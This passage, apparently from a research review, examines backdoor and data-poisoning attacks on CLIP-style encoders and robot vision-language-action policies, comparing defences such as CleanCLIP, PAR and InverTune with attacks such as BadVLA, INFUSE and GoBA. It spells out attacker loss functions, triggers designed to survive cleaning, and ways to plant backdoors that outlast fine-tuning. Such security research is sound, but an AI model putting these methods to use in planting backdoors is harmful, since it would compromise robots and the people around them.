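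They also trained both methods on their own poisoned versions of CC3M. The table gives attack success rates on ImageNet, with typical clean accuracy in the last row.

| Attack | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | Filter and retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, false captions | 100% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Patch, true captions | 95.0% | 0.0% | 19.9% | 0.0% |
| Photo filter as trigger | 78.7% | 14.6% | 54.5% | 9.6% |
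| Faint picture over the image | 75.9% | 51.4% | 53.6% | 0.6% |
| Targeted poisoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Clean accuracy | 17% | 12–15% | 17–18% | 16–17% |

Both training methods stop the standard patch and do much worse on triggers that cover the whole picture. RoCLIP's failure on targeted poisoning contradicts its original result. The target image would have appeared about 230 times here (0.01% of 2.3 million pairs), against 50 times in Yang and colleagues' main test. But they also report 12.5% attack success at far higher poisoning rates when RoCLIP used the pool every second epoch, so the number of copies alone may not explain the contradiction. The filter looks best in this comparison, although its designers ran it and the filter is the only method in the table that trains twice.

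### CleanCLIP

Most people who use CLIP start from pretrained weights, so they need a way to remove backdoors without the original training data. *CleanCLIP* fine-tunes both encoders on 100,000 clean image-caption pairs, using CLIP's usual loss plus a second loss that treats each modality separately. The second loss pulls each image's embedding towards the embedding of an altered copy and away from those of altered copies of other images, and it does the same for captions. The backdoor links a trigger in the image to a text such as "banana", so learning about images without any text should weaken that link.

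The average squared distance between the embeddings of a clean image and a copy carrying a faint noise trigger was 1.62 in the poisoned model, 0.57 after CleanCLIP, and 0.4 in a model trained without poisoned data. CleanCLIP needs clean data. When researchers pretrained on the poisoned data with its two losses, a patch backdoor still succeeded 91% of the time.

### Perturb and Recover

Singh, Croce and Hein, in *Perturb and Recover*, argue that CleanCLIP's success depends on which trigger the attacker picks. Their alternative, PAR, forces the encoders away from their poisoned state and uses CLIP's ordinary loss to recover the useful abilities. Let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the current embeddings of image $i$ and its caption, and let $x_i^0$ and $y_i^0$ be the embeddings that the poisoned encoders gave them. PAR minimises

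$$L_{\text{CLIP}}-\tfrac12\Big(\mathbf{1}[S_x\le\tau]\,S_x+\mathbf{1}[S_y\le\tau]\,S_y\Big),\qquad S_x=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert x_i-x_i^0\rVert^2$$

with $S_y$ defined in the same way for captions. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. While the average squared distance $S_x$ is below the threshold $\tau$, the loss rewards moving further away. Above it, only CLIP's loss remains.

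All embeddings have length one, so $S_x$ equals 2 minus twice the average cosine between new and old embeddings. The chosen threshold, $\tau=2.15$, corresponds to an average cosine of about −0.08, so a cleaned embedding typically points slightly more than 90 degrees away from the old one.

This formula has no term for the trigger and does not guarantee that the backdoor disappears. Applying the same rotation to all image and text embeddings could satisfy the distance condition while leaving every similarity unchanged, which would keep the backdoor. Experiments are needed to show whether training finds that solution or a clean one.

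### Why a striped patch survives

In their main experiment, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP model on about 400,000 image-caption pairs, of which 2,000 had a trigger in the image and a caption about bananas. They then cleaned the model with 250,000 other pairs from the same dataset. Besides the usual random-noise triggers, they designed structured ones: coloured stripes one pixel wide, rows of faint triangles, and the word "Watermarked" across the image. The table shows the share of triggered ImageNet images that the model labelled "banana".

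| Trigger | Before cleaning | CleanCLIP | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 99.2% | 14.2% | 6.3% |
| Striped patch | 99.8% | 62.3% | 42.4% |
| Noise over the whole image | 99.4% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Faint stripes over the whole image | 95.6% | 61.8% | 0.1% |
| Triangles over the whole image | 85.7% | 48.7% | 10.3% |
| Watermark text | 95.6% | 42.4% | 18.1% |

The paper also reports 14.5% for CleanCLIP on the noise patch. Clean accuracy fell from about 57% before cleaning to 53–54% after either method.

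CleanCLIP makes its altered copies with a standard set of strong distortions. The encoder learns to give the original and the distorted copy similar embeddings, which teaches it to ignore whatever the distortions add or destroy. Singh and colleagues think random noise resembles some of these distortions closely enough that the encoder also learns to ignore the noise trigger. Stripes don't resemble any of the distortions and remain visible after them. The clean data also contain no such stripes, so hardly anything in the training pushes the encoder to unlearn the stripe trigger.

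Two experiments support this account. In the first, the team gave the separate-modality loss up to 1,000 times its normal weight. Clean accuracy fell, but the striped patch worked about as well as before. In the second, they added stripes to CleanCLIP's distortions. The success rate fell from 61.8% to 0.1% for the faint whole-image stripes, but only from 42.4% to 34.6% for the watermark text. CleanCLIP can remove a trigger that the defender has guessed, but an attacker can choose another one.

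This explains CleanCLIP's gap between noise and stripes better than it explains PAR's. PAR also left a 42.4% attack success rate on the striped patch, and the paper gives no specific reason. PAR may depend more on the type of trigger than its formula suggests, because it adds random noise to half of the training images and cuts small pieces out of half of them. Without the noise, the attack success rate for faint whole-image stripes rose from 0.1% to 18.7%.

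PAR's lead on the striped patch is also less certain than the table suggests. PAR trained for ten epochs with its own learning-rate schedule, while CleanCLIP trained for five. With CleanCLIP's schedule, PAR left attack success at 51.5%, and results with its own schedule varied by about six points between runs. A higher learning rate let CleanCLIP reduce attack success to 16.8%, but clean accuracy then fell to 49.8%. A higher threshold let PAR remove the striped-patch backdoor completely, but it lost some further accuracy. For a given reduction in attack success on the striped patch, PAR gives up less accuracy than CleanCLIP. On faint whole-image stripes, PAR has a clear lead even with CleanCLIP's schedule, at 25.4% against 61.8%.

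Singh and colleagues also tested SigLIP, the encoder family that many newer robots use. The striped patch succeeded 99.8% of the time before cleaning, 56.8% after CleanCLIP and 36.6% after PAR. For the watermark text, the figures were 99.4%, 87.6% and 30.9%. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from about 75% to 68–70% with either method. The rate of finding the right caption for a picture fell from 85% to 80% with CleanCLIP and to about 73% with PAR. The team guessed the threshold for SigLIP without searching for a good one, so a better trade-off may exist.

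Each training step of either method takes 1.5 times as much compute as an ordinary CLIP step. Clean data are harder to get. With 50,000 pairs instead of 250,000, PAR left the striped patch with a success rate of 76.8%. The pairs also have to be clean, because 50 poisoned images among the 250,000 raised the success rate of the faint stripes from 0.1% to 10.7%. Synthetic images generated from captions avoid this problem. On a Vision Transformer, 250,000 of them left the striped patch with a success rate of 15.9%, compared with 50.1% for real pairs, although clean accuracy was 50.0% instead of 54.4%.

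### Reconstructing the trigger with InverTune

PAR changes the whole model because it assumes nothing about the backdoor. In *InverTune*, Sun, Li and colleagues try to find out what the backdoor does and then change as little of the model as possible.

They start by looking for the attacker's target. The defender computes a single noise pattern that makes the model misclassify as many images as possible, without aiming at any particular answer. In a clean model, the favoured wrong answer changes from one run to the next. In a backdoored model, the search tends to exploit the shortcut that the attacker left behind. If $P_{\text{adv}}(y)$ is the share of altered images that the model labels $y$, and $P_{\text{clean}}(y)$ is the share before the alteration, the suspected target is

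$$y_t=\arg\max_y\big(P_{\text{adv}}(y)-P_{\text{clean}}(y)\big)$$

In a model backdoored with BadCLIP to predict "mushroom", that label's share rose by 97 percentage points. The next largest rise was 2 points, for "agaric", a kind of mushroom. The signal was much weaker with BadEncoder, where "mushroom" rose by 4.2 points, though this was still well above the next label's rise of 0.6 points.

The defender then reconstructs a trigger for the suspected target as a pattern and a mask, as in DECREE. The search rewards patterns that move images towards the target's text, and penalises large patterns, visible changes and big shifts in the image's own embedding. The reconstructed trigger need not look like the attacker's as long as it activates the same backdoor. Reconstructed triggers succeeded 76 to 91% of the time.

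In the last step, the defender compares the network's activity with and without the reconstructed trigger, selects the layers and neurons that react most, and trains only those. One loss term makes their activity the same with or without the trigger. Another keeps the similarities between clean images and texts close to their values before this training.

InverTune uses 50,000 ImageNet pictures, 64 of them in the final step, and takes about two hours on one consumer graphics card. It reduced BadCLIP's success rate from 98.4% to 0.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 58.3% to 55.3%. The five other attacks fell to success rates of 1.1% or less. When one model had four backdoors, three still had success rates of 21 to 23% after one round, and a second round brought all four below 2.5%.

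The method depends on finding the right label. When Sun and colleagues deliberately gave it "agaric", a type of mushroom, the attack's success rate still fell to 1%, but with "bee" it remained at 79%. They searched ImageNet's 1,000 labels, which included the attackers' targets in their tests. They argue that a target outside the list will usually have a closely related label on it. That seems reasonable for mushrooms but less so for a particular person or a whole scene.

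### Checking images at prediction time

A defender who can't repair the encoder can still check each image as it arrives. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* takes this approach for rented encoders. STRIP, a method from supervised learning, overlays other pictures on the incoming image and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. The answer should vary for an ordinary image but stay the same for one with a strong trigger. On a classifier built on a backdoored image-only encoder, Li and colleagues found that STRIP caught 1.1% of triggered images when set to flag 1% of clean ones, no better than chance. They suspect that entanglement is again the cause, because triggered and clean images have such similar features that the overlays affect both alike.

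### Comparing the evaluations

The same defence can look strong or weak depending on who tests it. After CleanCLIP, BadCLIP on a ResNet-50 still succeeded 89.6% of the time in the attack's original paper, about 75% in Sun and colleagues' tests and 40.1% in Singh and colleagues'. Singh and colleagues had searched for better CleanCLIP settings, and their clean accuracy was nearly the same as in the original BadCLIP paper. Better tuning therefore removed more than half of the attack's apparent resistance. Results for CleanerCLIP vary too, with BadCLIP succeeding 1.6% of the time in the BadCLIP++ paper and 21.2% in Sun and colleagues' tests.

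PAR's results vary as well. On a Vision Transformer attacked with BadCLIP, it left an attack success rate of 18.2% in Singh and colleagues' PAR paper and 76.4% in Sun and colleagues' InverTune comparison. Sun and colleagues used a much lower learning rate for PAR because they could not reproduce its reported performance with the original rate on their larger dataset. Singh and colleagues also used a different version of the attack on this encoder, with BadCLIP's patch but not its special training procedure. InverTune left 0.2% on the same model, so its advantage over PAR is probably real, but the size of that advantage is uncertain.

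No published work seems to have tested InverTune against the stripes that defeated CleanCLIP. Of the six attacks it was tested on, the most similar uses a regular wave pattern over the whole image, and InverTune reduced that attack's success rate from 82.6% to 0.3%. InverTune searches for triggers without relying on a fixed list of distortions, so stripes may pose no special difficulty.

Defences are harder to test against attackers who know how they work, and the papers differ a lot in how seriously they try. Sun and colleagues gave their attacker every detail of InverTune and trained backdoors to resist reconstruction. In one case, the reconstructed trigger worked only 64% of the time, yet the final step still reduced the attack's success rate to 0.01%. Huang and colleagues let the attacker train CLIP to lower the poisons' outlier scores, but detection improved slightly. This result is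 encouraging, though it comes from one attempt by the defence's own designers. Singh and colleagues poisoned a cleaned model again and showed that PAR could clean it a second time. This addresses the concern that PAR's loss might return the model to its first poisoned state, but their attacker did not design a trigger to survive PAR. The main comparisons in these papers do not include attacks built to survive fine-tuning, such as BadCLIP++.

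Even a small loss of clean accuracy matters, because a builder usually doesn't know whether an encoder has a backdoor and may apply a defense to a clean one. Applying PAR to a clean CLIP model lowered its accuracy from 59.6% to 54.3%. InverTune lowered a clean model's accuracy from 59.7% to about 59%, so it is easier to justify as a routine precaution.

The largest gap for robots is that almost all the repair results above measure whether a triggered picture gets the attacker's text label or caption. Singh and colleagues note that their backdoors have no effect on systems that use only CLIP's image encoder, so these results apply to a robot like TidyBot, but we can infer little from them about OpenVLA. The BadVision attack on LLaVA does work through the image encoder alone, and its second version has no target. InverTune would have no label to find there. PAR might still work, since it needs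 no target, but it moves the embeddings so far that a builder would probably have to retrain every layer trained on the old ones.

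## Backdoored perception inside robot policies

A backdoored encoder harms a robot only if the altered features change how the robot moves. Several layers lie between the encoder and the motors, and the builder may have trained all of them on clean data. Experiments on robot policies show that only some errors in perception change the robot's movements.

### From camera image to movement

In OpenVLA-OFT, the upgraded OpenVLA with two cameras, the projector has three layers of weights with a nonlinear function between them. It converts the SigLIP and DINOv2 features into 512 tokens, which Llama 2 processes together with the instruction and the arm's current position. A small network called the action head then outputs the next eight movements. Each movement has seven numbers, three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper.

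Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FlipVLA*, disturbed an untampered OpenVLA-OFT at different points along this path and measured how much the movements changed:

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{8\times 7}\sum_{s=1}^{8}\sum_{k=1}^{7}\lvert A'_{s,k}-A_{s,k}\rvert$$

Here $A_{s,k}$ is the $k$-th number of the $s$-th movement on a normalised scale, and $A'_{s,k}$ is the same number after the disturbance. When the team switched off any one of the projector's 4,096 channels, the average change was about 0.001 or less. They treat 0.05 as the level at which damage becomes possible, so the later layers could lose a single channel with little effect on the movements.

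Zhao and colleagues also added a fixed amount to a single value at the input to several layers of the language model. Small additions hardly affected the movements or the share of tasks completed. Large additions at selected places in early layers changed the movements substantially and made the robot fail more often, while the places tested in deeper layers were less sensitive. Visual features enter at the first layer, so a large error in them passes through the whole language model. These tests don't show how much feature error a robot can tolerate, because they scanned for sensitive places and disturbed one value at a time, whereas a backdoored encoder would probably disturb many tokens at once.

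An error can also shrink or grow as the robot moves. After a slightly wrong movement, the next camera image shows the arm off course, and a good policy may correct the error. But if the trigger stays in view, the next movement may be wrong too, and the arm can end up in a position that none of the training demonstrations covered.

### BadVLA's two training stages

*BadVLA* (2025) describes a backdoor that exploits this path without adding false captions or wrong actions to the training data. The attacker is a company that trains the policy for a client. It controls training and knows all the weights, but it cannot change the architecture or how the client uses the robot.

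In stage one, the attacker keeps a copy of the clean model as a reference and trains only the perception part of the policy to minimise

$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert f(x_i)-f_{\text{ref}}(x_i)\rVert_2^2-\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert f(x_i\oplus\delta)-f(x_i)\rVert_2^2$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the list of features for input $x_i$, $f_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $x_i\oplus\delta$ is the same input with the trigger. The first term keeps the features of clean pictures close to those of the reference. The second has a minus sign, so training lowers the loss by moving triggered features away from clean ones, and $\alpha$ sets how much this counts.

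BadEncoder moves the features of triggered images towards those of a chosen reference image, whereas this loss has no target and only pushes them away from the clean features. The paper describes the result as an orthogonal subspace, although the loss has no term that makes the features orthogonal. In one test, the cosine similarity between the features of clean and triggered inputs fell from 0.98 to 0.21, which means the angle between them grew from about 11 degrees to about 78.

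In stage two, the attacker freezes the perception part and trains the rest of the policy, the language model and action layers, on clean demonstrations with correct actions. These parts learn to act on the features of clean pictures. When the trigger appears, they receive features unlike any in their training and have learned no sensible response to them. A builder who freezes an encoder without knowing it was tampered with, then trains a policy on top, would be doing much the same thing.

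Experiments that left out one part of the method at a time support this explanation. Without the term that separates triggered features, the attack almost never worked. Without the term that protects clean features, success on ordinary tasks fell to 74% on average and to 38% on the longest tasks. Without stage two, the robot completed no tasks even when the trigger was absent, evidently because stage one had changed the clean features enough to break the existing policy. A client who put only the tampered perception module into a working robot would therefore notice the failure at once, but one who trained the other layers to work with it could restore normal performance and leave the backdoor in place.

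### An attack success rate that counts failures

The main tests used OpenVLA in LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm handles household objects. The three triggers were a red mug, a red stick and a block of pixels added to the picture. Across the four groups of tasks, the backdoored policies completed 93 to 100% of tasks without a trigger and 0 to 5% with one. An untampered OpenVLA still completed 93 to 98% with the same triggers in view, so the mug and the stick did not cause the failures simply by being in the way. The success rates are all multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests that each is based on about 60 attempts.

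*BadVLA* defines its attack success rate as

$$\text{ASR}=\min\left(1,\;\Big(1-\frac{s_w}{\hat s_w}\Big)\frac{s_o}{\hat s_o}\right)$$

where $s_w$ and $s_o$ are the backdoored policy's task success rates with and without the trigger, and $\hat s_w$ and $\hat s_o$ are those of the untampered policy. For the pixel block on the longest tasks, $s_w$ was 0, $s_o$ was 95.0%, and the untampered policy scored 96.7% in both conditions. The ASR is therefore $95.0/96.7=98.2\%$. The robot failed every triggered attempt in this case, and the missing 1.8% comes from its slightly lower success without the trigger.

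This rate measures only whether the task fails, so an arm that misses a soup can counts the same as one that knocks it off the table. The attacker does not choose what the arm does instead of the task. In the published examples, the arm starts normally, then drifts further from its path until it fails to grasp the object. The paper does not establish whether an attacker could use this method to make the robot perform a particular wrong action.

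On OpenVLA, stage one changed only the projector and left SigLIP, the model's CLIP-style encoder, unchanged. The LIBERO results therefore show how a policy reacts to corrupted visual tokens, but they don't show that a corrupted SigLIP would produce such tokens.

The attack did change the image encoder of SpatialVLA, another robot policy, which uses SigLIP. On three simulated tasks, such as picking up a drink can, the backdoored policy succeeded 70% of the time without the trigger and never with it. The untampered policy succeeded 70% of the time with the trigger in view. These rates are all multiples of ten, so each may come from only ten attempts. This is the closest *BadVLA* comes to testing a backdoored CLIP-style encoder inside a robot, but the attacker also changed the projector.

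### A repeat with more trials and a real arm

*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the attack on OpenVLA with 500 attempts for each group of LIBERO tasks. The robot completed 94 to 99% of attempts without the trigger and failed all 2,000 with it. On π0.5, the success rate was 80 to 96% without the trigger and at most 0.6% with it.

They also tested the backdoored π0.5 on a physical arm, with a purple block as the trigger. With the trigger present, the arm put strawberries in a bowl in one of 30 attempts and completed a block-stacking task in one of 30. Without the trigger, it succeeded 17 and 28 times. An untampered π0.5 succeeded 26 and 30 times, so the backdoor noticeably reduced success on the strawberry task even without the trigger, and a builder who knew what success rate to expect might have noticed. The comparison includes no trials of the untampered policy with the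 purple block in view, so the extra object could have caused some of the failures. It probably doesn't explain most of them, because a mug or a stick had little effect on the untampered OpenVLA.

Fu and colleagues then examined how a small trigger could disrupt a whole scene. They passed the internal state of each image token through the language model's output layer and calculated an uncertainty score from the result. In ordinary scenes, this score varies across the image. With the trigger present, it becomes nearly uniform, which means the policy has lost some of the contrast between the objects it needs and the background. The team suggests that the trigger adds a common component to many tokens and obscures what is specific to each, although the mathematical argument for this explanation rests on simplifying assumptions. The proposed effect resembles the clustering that Carlini and Terzis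 measured in poisoned CLIP models.

### Planting a backdoor where fine-tuning changes little

A builder who downloads a policy usually trains it further. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes the image encoder as typically frozen or only lightly fine-tuned at this stage, but practice varies. *Dexbotic* (2025), a toolbox for building robot policies, still uses CLIP as its image encoder. Its developers froze CLIP while they trained the projector of their vision-language model, then updated the whole network.

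The evidence conflicts on whether BadVLA survives further training. The original paper reports attack success rates of 71 to 100% after fine-tuning each backdoored OpenVLA on the three groups of LIBERO tasks it had not yet learned. In each of the lower results, the rate equals the ratio of clean success rates, which implies that the robot failed every triggered attempt. But Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Inject Once Survive Later* that after clean fine-tuning, the robot completed 54 to 68% of LIBERO tasks with the trigger in view, and the attack success rate averaged 31.7%. They argue that BadVLA depends on the attacker influencing the user's fine-tuning. If the original tests kept the perception part frozen, as stage two does, that would explain much of the difference.

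Zhou and colleagues designed an attack called INFUSE for an attacker who controls the policy before its release and nothing afterwards. They first fine-tuned a clean OpenVLA-OFT on several sets of tasks and measured how much each module changed. The simplest of their measures is the average change in the weights:

$$D_m=\frac{1}{n_m}\sum_{w\in m}\lvert w_{\text{after}}-w_{\text{before}}\rvert$$

Here $m$ is a module with $n_m$ weights, and $w_{\text{before}}$ and $w_{\text{after}}$ are the values of a weight $w$ before and after fine-tuning. They also calculated a version that emphasizes weights that strongly affect the training loss, and compared the module's outputs on the same inputs before and after fine-tuning. They put all these measures on a common scale, averaged them, and picked the modules with the lowest averages.

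The image encoders, the projector and the language model changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the action head and the layer that reads the arm's position. The attacker trains only these stable modules, using poisoned demonstrations with a trigger such as a blue mug. The stable modules contain nearly all of the policy's weights, so the attacker freezes only a few small parts that users retrain heavily.

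On LIBERO, the backdoor's attack success rate after clean fine-tuning was 95.3% when the team had planted it in the stable modules, 42.2% when they had trained the whole model, and 10.8% when they had planted it only in the modules that change most. The table shows averages after clean fine-tuning, and the rates in its last two columns follow BadVLA's definition.

| Policy and test | Untampered, no trigger | INFUSE, no trigger | INFUSE, trigger | ASR of INFUSE | ASR of BadVLA |
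|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 96.4% | 95.0% | 3.1% | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 96.8% | 90.7% | 8.2% | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| SpatialVLA, SimplerEnv simulator | 42.7% | 40.8% | 0.7% | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, physical arm | 29.3% | 28.3% | 5.3% | 79.8% | 36.6% |

The attack success rate makes the physical result look stronger than the raw numbers do. The untampered arm already failed about 70% of its attempts, so the trigger caused roughly 23 more failures per hundred attempts. The effect on LIBERO is large by either measure. Fu and colleagues also reproduced INFUSE on LIBERO, and after clean fine-tuning the robot failed all 2,000 triggered attempts.

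Stable weights are probably only part of the explanation. BadVLA hides its backdoor in OpenVLA's projector, which Zhou and colleagues rank among the stable modules, yet in their tests clean fine-tuning removed most of the effect. INFUSE also trains the language model to respond to the trigger with specific wrong actions, which may make its backdoor more durable. The team did not plant a backdoor in the image encoder alone, so their results don't show how long a tampered SigLIP would keep its effect in a policy that the builder keeps training.

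### A printed word that sends a robot to the wrong object

The household study by Iranmanesh and Liu traces the effects of a wrong answer from CLIP through to a robot's gripper. The attack uses a sticker naming the object the robot is looking for. It happens at test time and leaves CLIP itself unmodified. All trials ran in Habitat, a simulator of furnished homes.

The robot software, HomeRobot, normally recognises objects with a detector called DETIC, which the researchers consider immune to printed words. They added a frozen CLIP encoder that compares every detected object with the name of the goal. If the highest similarity is above 0.28, CLIP's answer replaces DETIC's. Real goal objects scored between 0.28 and 0.30 and other objects between 0.17 and 0.25, so there was little room for a stricter threshold. The results apply to this modified robot. The researchers also fooled an unmodified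 system, EmbCLIP, but it navigates without picking anything up.

The modified robot picked up the wrong object in 40 of 59 episodes (67.8%). In 37 of them it took the sticker, and in the other three it took a knife lying in front of a partly hidden sticker. It delivered the wrong object to the requested place in seven episodes. In the other 33, it carried the object there but failed to put it down, a problem it also had with the right object before the attack.

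A brief mistake lasted because the robot stores each label in a three-dimensional map of the home and plans from that map without checking the label again. In several episodes, it saw the sticker, explored elsewhere for a few seconds and then came back to pick it up. Errors that scored above the threshold had their full effect on the robot. In the 19 episodes where the attack failed, the viewing angle or an obstacle kept the sticker's score below the threshold, and the robot behaved exactly as it had without the sticker.

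Some of these failures happen more easily in the simulator than they would in a home. The simulator doesn't model contact and completes a grasp whenever the robot is close enough to the item, so a robot can pick up a flat sticker that a real gripper might never grip. The researchers also placed the stickers where they would enter the camera's view before the real object did.

A poisoned CLIP that produced the same wrong score would put the same wrong label in the map, because the map does not record why CLIP gave that score. Iranmanesh and Liu propose that the robot store a label only after several views agree and check the object again just before grasping it, but they did not test either idea. Checking again could correct a misreading caused by an unusual angle, but a backdoored encoder would probably repeat its mistake while the trigger was visible.

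### No robot test of poisoned CLIP pretraining

No one appears to have published an experiment that poisons CLIP's pretraining data and then tests a robot built on the resulting encoder. Research on poisoned pretraining usually evaluates the labels the model assigns to images. For example, *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) defines a targeted attack as one that makes the model misclassify a particular test image.

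In *Everyday Object Meets Vision-and-Language Navigation Agent via Backdoor*, He et al. (2024) trained agents that follow written directions to behave abnormally when they see certain everyday objects, and tested them in both physical and digital environments. They implanted the backdoor while training the agents, at a later stage than an attacker who poisons web captions would, so their results don't show what false captions on the web would do.

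Multiplying the success rates from the separate studies would not give a valid estimate of the missing result. False captions train CLIP's final embedding and change its patch features only indirectly, while BadVLA shifts the visual features that the policy uses as far as it can. A poisoned SigLIP inside OpenVLA would also supply only some of the visual features, with DINOv2 supplying the rest, and its backdoor would have to survive training on 970,000 demonstrations. TidyBot acts directly on CLIP's label, so far fewer steps are untested. The main uncertainty is whether the trigger still works in the robot's own close-up photos.

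Some builders may avoid the risk from false captions by choosing image encoders trained without captions. *Patch Policy* (2026) kept every image encoder frozen and found that two of this kind, DINOv2 and WebSSL, led to better robot control than SigLIP 2. The paper recommends those two for robots.

Researchers could run a version of the missing experiment by fine-tuning a public CLIP model on poisoned pairs, as Singh and colleagues did, instead of pretraining one from scratch. They could then use the model in CLIPort or EmbCLIP, which both freeze the encoder. For comparison, they would also need a robot whose encoder had received the same amount of fine-tuning on clean pairs. BadVLA's first stage broke the policy even without a trigger, so a robot with a poisoned encoder could fail simply because its ordinary features had changed.

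## Poisoned demonstrations that link sights, words or poses to wrong actions

BadVLA corrupts a policy's perception of the scene and leaves the demonstrated actions correct. In poisoned demonstrations, the camera images are accurate, but the recorded arm takes the wrong action whenever a certain object, phrase or pose is present. A policy that imitates these recordings can learn the wrong action even if its image encoder works correctly.

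### How imitation links inputs to actions

Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *State Backdoor*, describe a policy as three encoders whose outputs a fusion network combines:

$$z_t=f_m\big(f_v(I_t),\,f_l(T),\,f_s(s_t)\big)$$

Here $I_t$ is the camera image at time $t$, $T$ is the instruction and $s_t$ lists the arm's joint positions. The encoders are $f_v$, $f_l$ and $f_s$, and $f_m$ is the fusion network. An action decoder then turns $z_t$ into a probability for each possible action $a_t$. Imitation learning makes the demonstrated actions more probable. If an attacker controls a share $\alpha$ of the examples, the loss is

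$$L=-(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\big[\log p(a_t\mid I_t,T,s_t)\big]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{poisoned}}\big[\log p(a_t\mid I_t,T,s_t)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over examples.

The policy's action depends on the image, the instruction and the pose, so any of them can carry a trigger. The loss doesn't measure whether the action carries out the instruction, just as CLIP's loss doesn't measure whether a caption is true. Suppose most recordings for "pick up the soup" show the arm fetching the soup, but a few also have a box of cookies on the table and show the arm fetching the box. The policy can fit all the recordings by learning to fetch the box when it is on the table and the soup otherwise.

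The attack can work with a sound image encoder, and it needs the encoder to register the box. The false link can form in the fusion network or the action decoder, so a frozen, untampered CLIP or SigLIP encoder gives no protection, and scanning it would probably find nothing. If the builder also trains the encoder, part of the link could form there. These possibilities follow from the training loss, but the published tests mostly measure what the robot does and don't locate the link in the network.

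Most of these recordings visibly mismatch the movement and the instruction, so they are not clean-label poisons. They are still harder to check than captions, because a task can be done correctly with many different movements.

### Task failure, one wrong action or a chosen sequence

Attack success rates for robot policies can measure very different outcomes. BadVLA counts any failure to complete the user's task. The attack in *TabVLA* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), since renamed DropVLA, forces one wrong action, such as opening the gripper. *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting such backdoors, gives the example of a robot that suddenly drops a knife. Other attacks make the robot carry out a whole sequence chosen by the attacker, such as picking up a different object and putting it somewhere else. This takes much more control than causing just any failure, because there are far more ways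 to fail than to complete the attacker's task. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* also lists gradual drift from the correct path.

### An object in the scene

*Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can only contribute data. The trigger in its attack, GoBA, is a box with a toxic-material label. Human operators ignored the instruction and steered the simulated arm in LIBERO to pick up the box and put it on the right side of the table. These recordings, paired with the original instructions, made up 10% of the training data.

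The team recorded whether the robot touched nothing, went for the box but didn't finish, or completed the attacker's goal. With the box present, π0, the predecessor of π0.5, completed the attacker's goal in 97.0% of attempts, and OpenVLA did so in 58.4%. OpenVLA failed the user's task in 98.9% of attempts, but in about 37% of attempts it went for the box without completing the attacker's goal. Counting only failures of the user's task would therefore make the attack look almost perfect. Neither policy got noticeably worse at its ordinary tasks.

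The color of the trigger object strongly affected the results, while its size made little difference. When objects were hard to grasp, the robot made more unfinished attempts and completed the goal less often. The robot's skill therefore limits what an attacker can make it do, which may explain part of the gap between the two policies. Untampered OpenVLA completed 54 to 88% of ordinary tasks, depending on the task group, while π0 completed 85 to 99%.

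### A phrase, with or without an object

In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduce BackdoorVLA, an attack that uses an object and an odd word in the instruction together as triggers. They added both triggers to 4% of the demonstrations and replaced the movements in those demonstrations with those of another task. In LIBERO, the robot carried out the attacker's chosen sequence in 75.4% of triggered attempts with OpenVLA, 51.6% with SpatialVLA and 48.2% with π0-fast, a variant of π0 that outputs its movements as tokens.

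Li and colleagues also trained policies with only one of the triggers. Averaged over the three models, the attack succeeded 66.7% of the time with the word alone, 46.2% with the object alone and 58.4% with both. Adding the object to the word made the attack weaker. A word is probably easier to learn because it produces the same tokens every time, whereas an object looks different from each angle.

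The contrast was greatest in a group of LIBERO tasks that share one scene and differ only in the instruction. On these tasks, the trigger word redirected OpenVLA in every attempt, while the trigger object did so in 5.3%. The object may have had so little influence because a policy has to rely on the instruction to tell these tasks apart. But that can't be the whole explanation, because every trigger redirected π0-fast in less than 12% of attempts on the same tasks.

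In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) trained a policy to misbehave only when the arm's pose input carried a trigger and the instruction ended with a tag containing the word "disrupt". Writing the tag in lower case made no real difference, but ordinary phrases such as "attack now" never activated the backdoor, so the policy seems to respond to the tag's wording rather than its meaning. A different tag switched the attack off completely, even with the pose trigger still present.

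### The arm's starting pose

State Backdoor needs nothing added to the scene or the instruction. Its trigger is a small shift $t$ in the joint positions from which the arm starts. Guo and colleagues search for the shift that minimises

$$O(t)=\lambda_1 f_1(t)+\lambda_2 f_2(t)+\lambda_3\lVert t\rVert^2$$

where $f_1$ is a substitute policy's loss on the wrong actions from the shifted pose, $f_2$ is its loss on the correct actions from the normal pose, and the $\lambda$ values are weights. The last term keeps the shift small enough to escape notice. The attacker also has to set the arm's pose later, which a maintenance technician could do during calibration.

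The wrong actions are the normal ones with every movement reversed. On SmolVLA, a small policy with 450 million parameters, reversed movements gave an attack success rate of about 90%, compared with 68 to 76% for random movements. Random movements also damaged the policy's normal performance. Guo and colleagues think random movements vary too much for the policy to learn a consistent response.

With 10% of the data poisoned, the attack success rate on a real SO-101 arm was above 90% in 24 of 25 combinations of five models and five tasks, and 89.5% in the other. An attack counted as successful if the arm failed its task, and the attacker did not choose a new task for it. The comparison includes no trials of an untampered policy starting from the shifted pose, so the unusual start could have caused some of the failures.

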